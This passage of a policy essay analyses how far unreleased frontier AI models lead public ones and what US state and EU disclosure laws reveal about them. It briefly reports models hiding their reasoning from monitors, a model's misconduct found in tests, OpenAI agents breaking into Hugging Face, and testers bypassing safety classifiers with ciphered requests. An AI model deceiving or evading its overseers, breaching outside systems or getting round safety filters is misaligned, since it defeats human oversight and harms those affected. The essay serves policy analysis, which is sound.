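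The count of 17 overstates the pressure a little, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks in the spring of 2026 before OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it. A delay shared by all companies also wouldn't show up in the turnover. If each of them held every model for six months, the lead would change hands just as often. So the turnover is good evidence that no single company can easily let its lag grow while its rivals keep releasing, but weaker evidence that the lag is short.

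Boasting and leaks also limit what companies can hide, and several participants in the interview study mentioned both. OpenAI's olympiad announcement is an example of boasting. Leaks usually reveal only a codename and a brief description, so outsiders can learn that a model exists without learning how good it is.

Buck guessed that an AI company employee's private information would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and said the company staff he had asked gave a similar median. At 15 ECI points a year, 2.5 months is about 3 points. His figure covers everything useful for AI safety, and he considered details of safety training more valuable than early knowledge of a model's abilities, so it isn't a direct estimate of the capability gap. He is also unusually well connected, and someone who hears no industry gossip would be further behind. A commenter on his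 post added that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before the company knows it will succeed, so outsiders may be further behind on methods than on finished models.

Buck's main exception was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He dates its origin to November 2023 at the latest, when word of a project called Q* got out, ten months before OpenAI released anything based on it. In the summer of 2024, before that release, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the capable models in its laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (quoted in Willison 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took this to mean that no major leap was near, and Gary Marcus saw it as confirmation that scaling had reached a plateau.

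OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September. By December the full version scored 142.7, against 129.3 for the GPT-4o of that November, a lead equal to almost eleven months of progress at 15 points a year. Murati named no ability or score, so nobody can show that she was wrong. She may have been comparing only finished models, not early research results. But her listeners drew a conclusion about the future from a remark about the present, and that conclusion proved wrong within months. Murati also had a reason to describe the gap as small. OpenAI's safety strategy at the time relied on letting the public get used to each new model, and a large hidden lead would have undermined it.

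### The case that the gap has grown

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and others wanted to stop training them. Mills also reported that no internal model had yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

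The phrase "far more powerful" came without scores, but a rough calculation suggests what it could mean at Anthropic. The company's newest public model that week, Claude Fable 5.2, came from a model that had finished training in August or September. At the pace METR estimated, a model three months newer would be about 6 points ahead on Anthropic's index. In April, Mythos Preview was only about 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's best model on general sale. Mills's sources could therefore be right even if Anthropic's lag was no longer than a few months, because each month now brings more progress than before. The pretraining record OpenAI published that month also shows an unreleased model ahead of every released one.

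More than two dozen sources are many for a story of this kind, and neither company denied the claim in the replies that Mills quotes. But the sources are not all independent. Some were outside the two companies and may have known the models only from what others told them. Colleagues inside a company use the same internal models and discuss the same messages and results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. People alarmed by what they see are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, also relied on people he knew at the laboratories when he wrote that their attitudes had begun to shift in June, as models became more persistent (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

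A wish to raise the value of their shares poorly explains why employees would tell this story. Employees who own shares may gain if investors believe their company has something extraordinary in reserve, but a model too dangerous to sell earns nothing from customers. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in premarket trading on the day of the report, though nothing shows that the report was the cause. Employees who want a slowdown have a different motive, since an alarming account may persuade legislators. In response to the report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year.

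The interview study suggests that sincere people at these companies would still see things differently from outsiders. Participants said that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave academia for frontier companies, and one who had worked at such a company described the effect of seeing predicted obstacles overcome year after year. Academics described the opposite pressure, with one saying that colleagues who raise the idea of self-improving AI risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff know more than academics about unreleased models, but a company's culture can affect how they interpret what they know.

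### What became of earlier claims

Insiders have made many claims about unreleased models, some of them about abilities that outsiders could later check. Early in 2025 Sam Altman said that an internal OpenAI model ranked among the world's 50 best competitive programmers and would probably be first by the end of the year (21CTO's *OpenAI’s Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*). The claimed top-50 ranking looks sound, since an OpenAI system earned a gold-level score at that year's programming olympiad, which would be surprising from a much weaker programmer. Whether the prediction came true depends on which contest one counts, because no single ranking covers both people and AI models.

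The Information reported that Altman told colleagues in early December 2025 that a reasoning model OpenAI was about to launch was "ahead" of Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. He presumably meant GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December. It beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points on Epoch AI's index, but the 90% interval around GPT-5.2's score is about nine points wide. His claim was defensible, but an outsider expecting a clear lead would have been disappointed.

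A claim from January 2025 held up much less well. Axios' *Coming soon* (2025) reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would announce within weeks a breakthrough that unleashed "Ph.D.-level super-agents". Meyer's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025) called the article "rather breathless" and quoted its promise of "a true replacement for human workers". Xataka On repeated Axios' statement that OpenAI employees were "jazzed and spooked by recent progress". The day after the Axios report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built human-level AI and told his followers to cut their expectations by "100x" (Fortune, 2025).

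OpenAI launched two agents that winter, one to operate a web browser and one to write research reports, but neither could replace human workers in general. Its o3-mini, released on 31 January, scored 141.4 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o1. The excitement may still have been honest, because OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier, and that model set a new record in April. In this case the insiders were right that a stronger model existed but badly wrong about what it would be able to do and how soon.

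This precedent matters for the 2026 report, which comes from the same outlet and also relies on unnamed sources. The newer report has firmer support in mathematics, where Mills could point to results from unreleased models at both companies, some with computer-checked proofs. Her sources' claims about reasoning in other fields, and about models that hide their thinking from monitors, have no comparable check.

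Other claims are too vague to test. In March 2026 Altman told staff to expect a "very strong model" within weeks that could "really accelerate the economy", according to The Decoder. If that model, codenamed Spud, was GPT-5.5, he was right about the timing. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points above GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, compared with the 2.0 expected from the usual trend. That gain doesn't show whether the model was "very strong", and its effect on the economy would take years to measure. Jerry Tworek's 2025 promise of a "much better version" of the olympiad model can't be tested either, because OpenAI never published the original's scores on standard tests.

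Altman made another remark of this kind in August 2025, soon after the GPT-5 launch. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", for lack of computing capacity. This was very probably true, since the olympiad model existed. But a company nearly always has something better than its current product, even when progress is slow, because it is working on the next one or has a version that costs too much to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of companies that are still progressing have a better unreleased model, and 80% of companies that have stalled do too. An outsider who initially put the chance of a stall at 10%, and who believed Altman completely, should lower it only to about 9%.

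## What governments are told about unreleased models

Altman mentioned OpenAI's better models voluntarily, and he gave no scores. A disclosure obligation, a legal duty to give a government specified information about a model or its risks, could produce firmer evidence. An official trying to tell whether a run of modest releases reflects a plateau needs to know whether a stronger unreleased model exists and how strong it is. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all cover some unreleased models. But their drafters wanted to prevent disasters, and none of these laws requires a company to report how fast its models are improving.

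### Risk, capability and pace

Most of the duties concern risk, which depends on what a model can do, who can use it, which systems it can reach and how closely people watch it. If a company's best internal model gained 15 points on the ECI in a year while the company added monitoring and cut the model's access to its network, the company could truthfully report low risk at both ends of the year. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as low, and METR later estimated that the company was then progressing almost twice as fast as before. Reported risk can also rise while capability stays the same, for example if a company lets an old model edit its training code.

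A duty to report capability would require a dated score or a dated comparison with a released model. Measuring the pace of progress takes a series of them. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have 90% intervals six to nine points wide. If the errors in successive scores are independent, two scores three months apart give a yearly rate with a standard error of 10 to 15 points, about as large as the rate itself. Five quarterly scores over a year reduce the error to between 2 and 4 points, enough to distinguish a gain of 15 points a year from no gain.

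### The rules side by side

The state entries in the table follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois text is the engrossed version, which is earlier than the signed act and may differ from it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

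| Rule | Trigger | Is an unreleased model covered? | Content | Recipient | Frequency | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, but only its risks | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same, for models at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes, but only its risks | Same, plus the company's owners and contacts | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts; company details every two years | 1 January 2027 |
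| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Yes, but only its risks | Same summary, plus a redacted audit of compliance | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or an agreed schedule; yearly audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the company learns that it will | Disputed | Proof that the model meets the condition | European Commission | Once per model, within two weeks | 2 August 2025 |
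| EU Code of Practice, model report | Company places a model on the market | Disputed | Capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards | European Commission's AI Office | Per model, with updates after material changes | 2 August 2025 |

### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duty to report on internal use applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

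A California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The state's emergency office lists the law's start date as 1 January 2026 (Cal OES, 2025). Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the third party gets it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model used only by its own staff and an evaluator such as METR. Business partners do count as third parties, so if Mythos Preview was above the law's compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report when it opened the model to partners in April 2026. A system card can serve as the report.

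For models that stay inside the company, SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The company doesn't have to name its unreleased models or disclose how many it has, when they were trained or how they scored. One summary could cover public and unreleased models together.

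An official would probably still hear about some large advances. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If its summary omitted an unreleased model that had crossed such a threshold, the company might be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the law forbids, with a penalty of up to $1 million. But a model could be far better at mathematics, law or office work without changing the assessment. The ban also probably doesn't cover claims about the pace of progress, such as a chief executive telling officials that it had levelled off.

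Quarterly summaries would arrive early enough to be useful. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. A company that filed at the end of March would have reported such a model five weeks after staff began using it and a week before Anthropic announced it. Model 2, whose training ended in July, could have appeared in a filing at the end of September, five weeks before METR published its findings. The filings are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether any company reported a model this early. Under the California text, a company can also choose a longer schedule if it is reasonable and the company tells the state in writing.

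The internal-use summaries may not circulate widely within government. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and tells the emergency office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It lets officials pass reports of safety incidents and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. A federal official trying to judge the pace of AI might never see one.

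New York's law is stronger on this point. The office that receives the summaries may send them to other government bodies, and developers need its agreement to submit them on any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation if it finds they would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps ask for capability scores without a new statute. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act also requires large developers to register. The registration identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, but none of its models.

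Illinois' signed law retains the regular summaries of risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law the same start date as New York's. The engrossed text adds an annual audit by an independent third party, who may see whatever the work reasonably requires, including unredacted documents. The auditor could easily learn about an unreleased model, but their task is to judge whether the company follows the law and its own procedures, and the company sends the state a redacted copy of the report. The engrossed text also delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028.

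Reports of safety incidents could reveal an unreleased model indirectly, because all three states ask whether an incident involved internal use. Companies have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states. But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but not in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's misconduct in its own tests, so that model might never have led to a report.

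Employees could fill some of the gap in what governments are told. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. It would not protect an employee who reported only that an internal model was half a year ahead of the public one.

### The European Union

The EU's notification rule comes closest to requiring companies to disclose that a model exists. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for large training runs in advance, so a notice could arrive before training ends. It would show the rough size of the run but not how good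 the resulting model was, and as OpenAI's Orion showed, a larger run does not always produce a correspondingly better model.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the duty covers a model that never leaves the company, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal use usually counts as placing a model on the market. They draw on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, a co-author of the 2025 Apollo Research paper on internal deployment. Under the Act, a company puts an AI *system* into service when it supplies the system for its own use. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider who builds its own *model* into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.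 Using a model inside a company normally means connecting it to code, tools and data, which makes it part of a system.

The best reply comes from the same recital, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI research is essential to an AI company's products. A company could say that an internal research assistant is a convenience. The Commission could answer that a model that writes much of the next product's training code is part of how the company makes that product. That answer seems stronger as models take on more of the work, but Kwon and Casper acknowledge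 that key boundaries remain untested.

The same question, whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, decides whether officials get the detailed report that the Code of Practice requires, with test results and descriptions of capabilities. Kwon and Casper say that for internal-only models officials would mostly receive a company's general safety framework, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. This seems hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market for one duty, it should presumably count for the other, and the Commission would then know more about unreleased models than any American state. If it doesn't count, the Commission may learn very little.

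### Executive Order 14110

The federal government once imposed a reporting requirement triggered by training a model. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois' threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very capable "dual-use" models. The companies had to report any current or planned training, how they protected it, who owned and held the trained parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where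 the clusters were and how powerful they were.

These duties didn't depend on release. A company would have had to report a model even if it kept it for its own researchers, and officials would have known about the training run before the model existed. The test results would also have given the government some direct evidence of capability, though mainly in dangerous fields such as weapons and hacking.

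In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to give notice every quarter of training runs above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

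The department didn't publish the companies' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew about Orion or Claude 3.5 Opus while journalists were arguing over them, or whether either training run was large enough to require reporting. For most of the next year, no comparable US reporting requirement was in force. GPT-5 came out during that gap, five days after the EU's requirements took effect, so the White House advisers who commented on it had no mandatory reports to check their impressions against.

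### Testing by invitation

Government testers can measure a model's abilities directly, if a company lets them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, tested o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The deals that Sriram Krishnan helped to broker in 2026 extended early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

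Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful requests. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including requests disguised in cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

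A tester who uses a model for a week learns far more about its strength than a reader of a risk summary. But the company chooses what to share and when, and testing before release follows the release calendar. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that testers will see a model with no planned launch, such as 3.5 Opus after Anthropic dropped it. The institutes also focus on security risks, so their results provide little information about general progress.

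Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but none of the commitments that CNA reported requires a company or its auditor to tell the government about an unreleased model.

### How a model can escape each rule

Kwon and Casper examined the California, New York and EU rules as they stood in January 2026, together with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. Companies can argue that a system falls outside a rule's scope. Assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which systems exist.

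The paper's main criticism of the California law's scope is that a company must review its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law never defines "extensively". Suppose 200 researchers use a new model every day for two months while post-training continues. The company could call this development and postpone its review. The clause on quarterly summaries doesn't use the word and covers any assessment of risk from internal use, so a company that wanted to keep the new model out of the summaries could more simply delay assessing it separately. The company must still follow its published framework, which has to explain how it handles internal risk, so a long delay could break the law, but a delay of some weeks might not.

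The easiest way to keep a model outside New York's act is to keep it out of the state, because the act covers only models that are at least partly developed, deployed or operating there. A company could train its best model in Texas, let only its California staff use it and sell an older one in New York. The act would then cover the older model but not the best one.

Illinois passed its law after the paper came out, but as in the other two states, a model can fall outside the law if its training compute is below the threshold. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. If the company and the law count compute the same way, those models aren't legally frontier models, however capable they are. The threshold will also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei once guessed, a model that takes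 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ a year later and no longer be covered, though it would be just as capable. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

A company could avoid the EU's rules by keeping an internal model out of Europe. Kwon and Casper point out that it could also avoid reassessing a covered model by changing it gradually. The Code of Practice requires a new assessment when a company has reason to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety case, and the company makes that judgement. If it trained a model a little further every week and gave it one new tool a month, it could call each change immaterial, even though the model would be much stronger by the end of the year than when it was assessed.

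The federal bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy access to code, training data and trained parameters on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't affect a developer that never released its model. Kwon and Casper add that the department would have to know which developers to ask, and a purely internal system gives no outward sign that it exists.

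That last point is weaker for the leading companies than for obscure ones. Officials don't need a register to know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, and they can watch these companies build data centres. But they don't have a list of the models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit plans before testing begins.

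### What a report on capability could contain

California's law and the EU Code both require companies to report on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues object that neither specifies what a company should disclose about it. They sort possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Capabilities matter most for judging whether progress has stalled. They suggest that companies explain how their internal models relate to the public ones, where abilities differ sharply, and what share of internal computing goes to unreleased models. They also suggest that companies run internal models on a few public benchmarks after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Reports on that schedule would give officials the dated scores they need to estimate the rate of progress.

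Kwon and Casper set out options and their tradeoffs without recommending any. One is to build on California's confidential summaries by also requiring the underlying test data and methods. Another is to tie duties to what a system does, so that a company couldn't avoid them by calling its work research, though regulators would struggle to verify companies' claims about their systems. A third is to limit the total computing a model uses inside the company, which would be easier to check but might be a poor measure of risk.

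Companies would have real objections to such reports. If a regulator leaked one, rivals could learn about a new pretraining run long before release, and news that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research could lead others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think that confidential filings and rounded figures would address most of these concerns. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks they recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to saturation for the most capable models. A regulator could then receive nearly identical scores from a company whose models were still improving.

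## Whether disclosure to governments would prevent a misreading

Proposals for better reports on internal models usually assume that officials who know more will judge better. Applied to the mistake of taking a pause in releases for a plateau, the argument runs as follows:

1. Officials misjudge the pace of AI because they see only released models.
2. Company reports would show them the internal frontier.
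3. Officials would read the reports, believe them and use them.
4. So officials would misjudge the pace less often, or by less.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each of them is only partly true.

### Whether missing information is the problem

The best evidence that officials lack information is that better-informed people lacked it too. According to thezvi, many readers of METR's November report came to expect faster progress, although they could already use every public model. Companies make the same point about governments. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* treats knowing how the strongest models are changing as a condition of effective governance.

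Officials can misjudge AI even when the relevant facts are available. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model when White House advisers commented on GPT-5. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member, describes officials and outside allies who had spent a year playing down the dangers of frontier AI. A draft executive order that leaked about seven months earlier called frontier AI's potential for catastrophe a "purely speculative suspicion". A confidential filing would probably not have changed its drafters' minds.

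Yet the same administration moved quickly once people knew what one model could do. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order on government testing of frontier models before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the government then used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's scores, and its partners were finding flaws in real software, so officials didn't need a reporting law to learn about the danger. Officials do seem to respond to facts about unreleased models, at least when the facts are alarming and easy to grasp, but a growth rate is neither alarming nor easy to grasp.

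### How far one report would move an official

In the earlier invented example, six silent months raised the chance that a company's progress had stalled from 10% to 25%. Suppose an official then receives a report on the company's internal models. If there is progress, a clear report shows it 90% of the time. If there is none, noisy tests and hopeful staff still produce a report of progress 10% of the time. After a report of progress, the chance of a stall falls to 3.6%:

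0.25 × 0.10 / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.90) = 3.6%

Now suppose the company redacts so much that the report shows progress 60% of the time when there is progress and 40% of the time when there is none. The same good news cuts the chance of a stall only to 18%:

0.25 × 0.40 / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 18%

The clear report lowers an official's estimate of the odds of a stall by a factor of nine, and the redacted one lowers it by a factor of 1.5. The official would need six redacted reports in a row to learn as much as from one clear report. At one report a quarter, that takes a year and a half, and it works only if the errors in the reports are independent. If the company removes the same pages every time, the later reports add little to the first.

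A clear report of no progress moves the official the other way, from 25% to 75%:

0.25 × 0.90 / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 75%

Disclosure would therefore confirm a real plateau as well as expose a false one. Companies rarely publicise failed training runs, so an official may have no other way to learn of them. A single report of no progress would still be wrong a quarter of the time in this example, which is a reason to wait for a second. If the second also showed no progress, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance of a stall would be 96%.

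Real redactions hide some facts more than others. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative but left METR's conclusions in place. An official who trusts METR can treat its published estimate almost as if it were an unredacted report, but the officials who are hardest to convince, those who don't trust METR, have little evidence left to examine.

### What a useful report would contain

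To interpret a flat stretch in releases, an official has to know whether research has stalled, the company is holding models back, or it has paused training. Five pieces of information would usually be enough to determine which.

| Item | If progress has stalled | If the company is holding models back | If the company has paused training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a fixed test set | New internal models score about the same as released ones | New internal models score clearly higher | No newer model to score |
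| Dates when training ended | Recent | Recent | None since the pause |
| Computing power spent on training | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Lower |
| Internal use | Staff mostly keep the released model | Staff move to the unreleased one | No change |
| Reason for not releasing | Too little gain for the cost | Safety, cost or an advantage in research | No finished model to release |

Test scores are the most informative part of a disclosure, because training dates and computing power look the same whether research has stalled or the company is holding a model back. Internal use is a good check on the scores, since a company can pick a flattering test but its engineers are unlikely to switch to a model that doesn't help them. This check fails if the new model is too expensive even for staff to use. The company's stated reason for not releasing a model is the easiest item to misrepresent,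 so it is worth little without the others.

Dated scores can also be less sensitive than they sound. METR needed Models 2, 3 and 4 to tell a single jump from a faster trend. Anthropic let METR publish the months the models' training ended, which The Indian Express lists, and a chart that included their scores, but redacted the explanation of how it had improved the models.

Charnock and colleagues' table of suggested disclosures includes the benchmark scores and computing shares described earlier. On usage, they also ask how long the models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They ask how internal models relate to public ones as well, and the answer would help an official estimate the shortfall S, for example if the company trained the public model on the internal one's output.

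Their table doesn't include when training ended, how much computing power it took, or why the company hasn't released the model. These omissions are understandable, since they wrote it mainly to help outsiders judge safety. But without training dates, an official who received scores every 90 days still couldn't tell whether the company had just finished training a new model or had held it for half a year.

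Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies: Policymakers Need Visibility Today* on 23 November 2026. Its title is about urgency, while Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what a report should contain. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the same autumn, also differs from their approach. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The same method would suit claims about the pace of progress. For example, a company could claim that its best internal model was no more than five points ahead of its best public one, and evaluators could test both models.

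A third proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would cover internal use but not necessarily the models' scores.

Reports that cover only risk would leave a large gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for faster research. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version of Anthropic's report discussed this possibility more openly than the public one.

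Incident reports are not a substitute either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of this and similar incidents through companies, independent researchers and government testers. Governments can also infer little from an incident about the size of a model's lead.

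### Secrets, rivals and flattering measures

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies could object to reporting to governments on the same grounds. The objection is weak for scores, which reveal as little as a growth rate does, and stronger for training dates and computing power, which a rival could use to infer when the next model will come out. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some details to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. OpenAI went further in November, when it published its pretraining record and, according to thezvi in *AI #196*, called on other companies to do the same.

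Leaks are harder to rule out, since a report could be stolen from any regulator that holds it. But a few dated numbers are worth far less to a thief than the model itself. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing trained parameters from American companies, which would give it wider access to frontier models than the US government has. If he is right, companies protect less than they suppose by withholding reports from Washington.

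A more serious problem arises when a company chooses its own measures. Suppose it can run five tests, each with a 10% chance of showing progress when there is none, and reports only the best result. Even in a stall, at least one test will show progress 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). A company that is progressing will almost always have a good result to report. After such a report, the official should put the chance of a stall at 12%, compared with 3.6% after a report of progress on a test fixed in advance.

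Charnock and colleagues' proposal could still make progress look like a plateau, because it asks for scores on benchmarks that the company itself considers relevant. A regulator could prevent this by naming the tests before the reporting period starts, and by running old and new tests side by side whenever it replaces one that models have nearly mastered. Log-perplexity would avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores but miss the gains from post-training, so a report would also need a score from the finished model.

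### Whether officials would read the reports and believe them

*What Should Be Done* said in June that nobody its author knew in the Trump administration had experience of frontier AI. The government had hired a head for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. The centre's other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos Preview and could not talk to other agencies. The author now has a connection to OpenAI, though he says he does not speak for it.

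The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so quarterly reports would total about twenty a year. A small office could compare the scores in those reports, but checking their accuracy would require testing the models, which takes more people. The institute examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release, under which a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the centre had the capacity to run the tests.

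Officials also have to decide what to ask for. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, says that policymakers rely on faith in the companies, but that it is doubtful they could design good safety standards yet. That doubt applies less to disclosure. Officials must know what makes a model safe before they can write a safety standard, but they can ask for five dated facts if they know what they want to find out. The agencies that receive the reports would still have to make some choices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) stresses that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

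Secrecy inside government could keep the facts from legislators. In June 2026, Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models up to thirty days before release. De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She points out that the government has long published the export-control thresholds that trigger a review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A government could similarly publish one rounded number each quarter showing how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, without naming the company. Legislators would know whether the gap was growing, though people could guess the company's identity if it were far ahead of the others.

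As long as American companies lead, a foreign developer's secret model doesn't change the internal frontier, which is the best model anywhere. But if a Chinese developer secretly took the lead, American companies could truthfully report a slowdown of their own, and officials would wrongly conclude that the whole field had slowed.

Some officials discount whatever companies tell them, with some reason, since a company may want to impress investors or obtain rules that burden its rivals. Suppose an official gives a clear report half weight, treating it half of the time as no better than a coin toss. Good news then has a 70% chance of appearing if progress continues and a 30% chance if it has stalled, so good news lowers the official's estimate of the chance of a stall from 25% to 12.5%. That is worse than the result of fully believing the report, but better than the result of a heavily redacted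 one.

### How governments reacted in November 2026

METR's estimate, Mills's report, OpenAI's pretraining record and Anthropic's training delay all became public within a month, giving governments more public evidence about internal models than they had ever had.

Amodei's proposals for legislation included the power to block training or releases, mandatory risk assessments, audits by evaluators working inside companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. The White House response was cool. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays an Axios report of early December, David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. His objection is to the proposed rules, not the evidence, so someone who shares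 it can still accept that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before.

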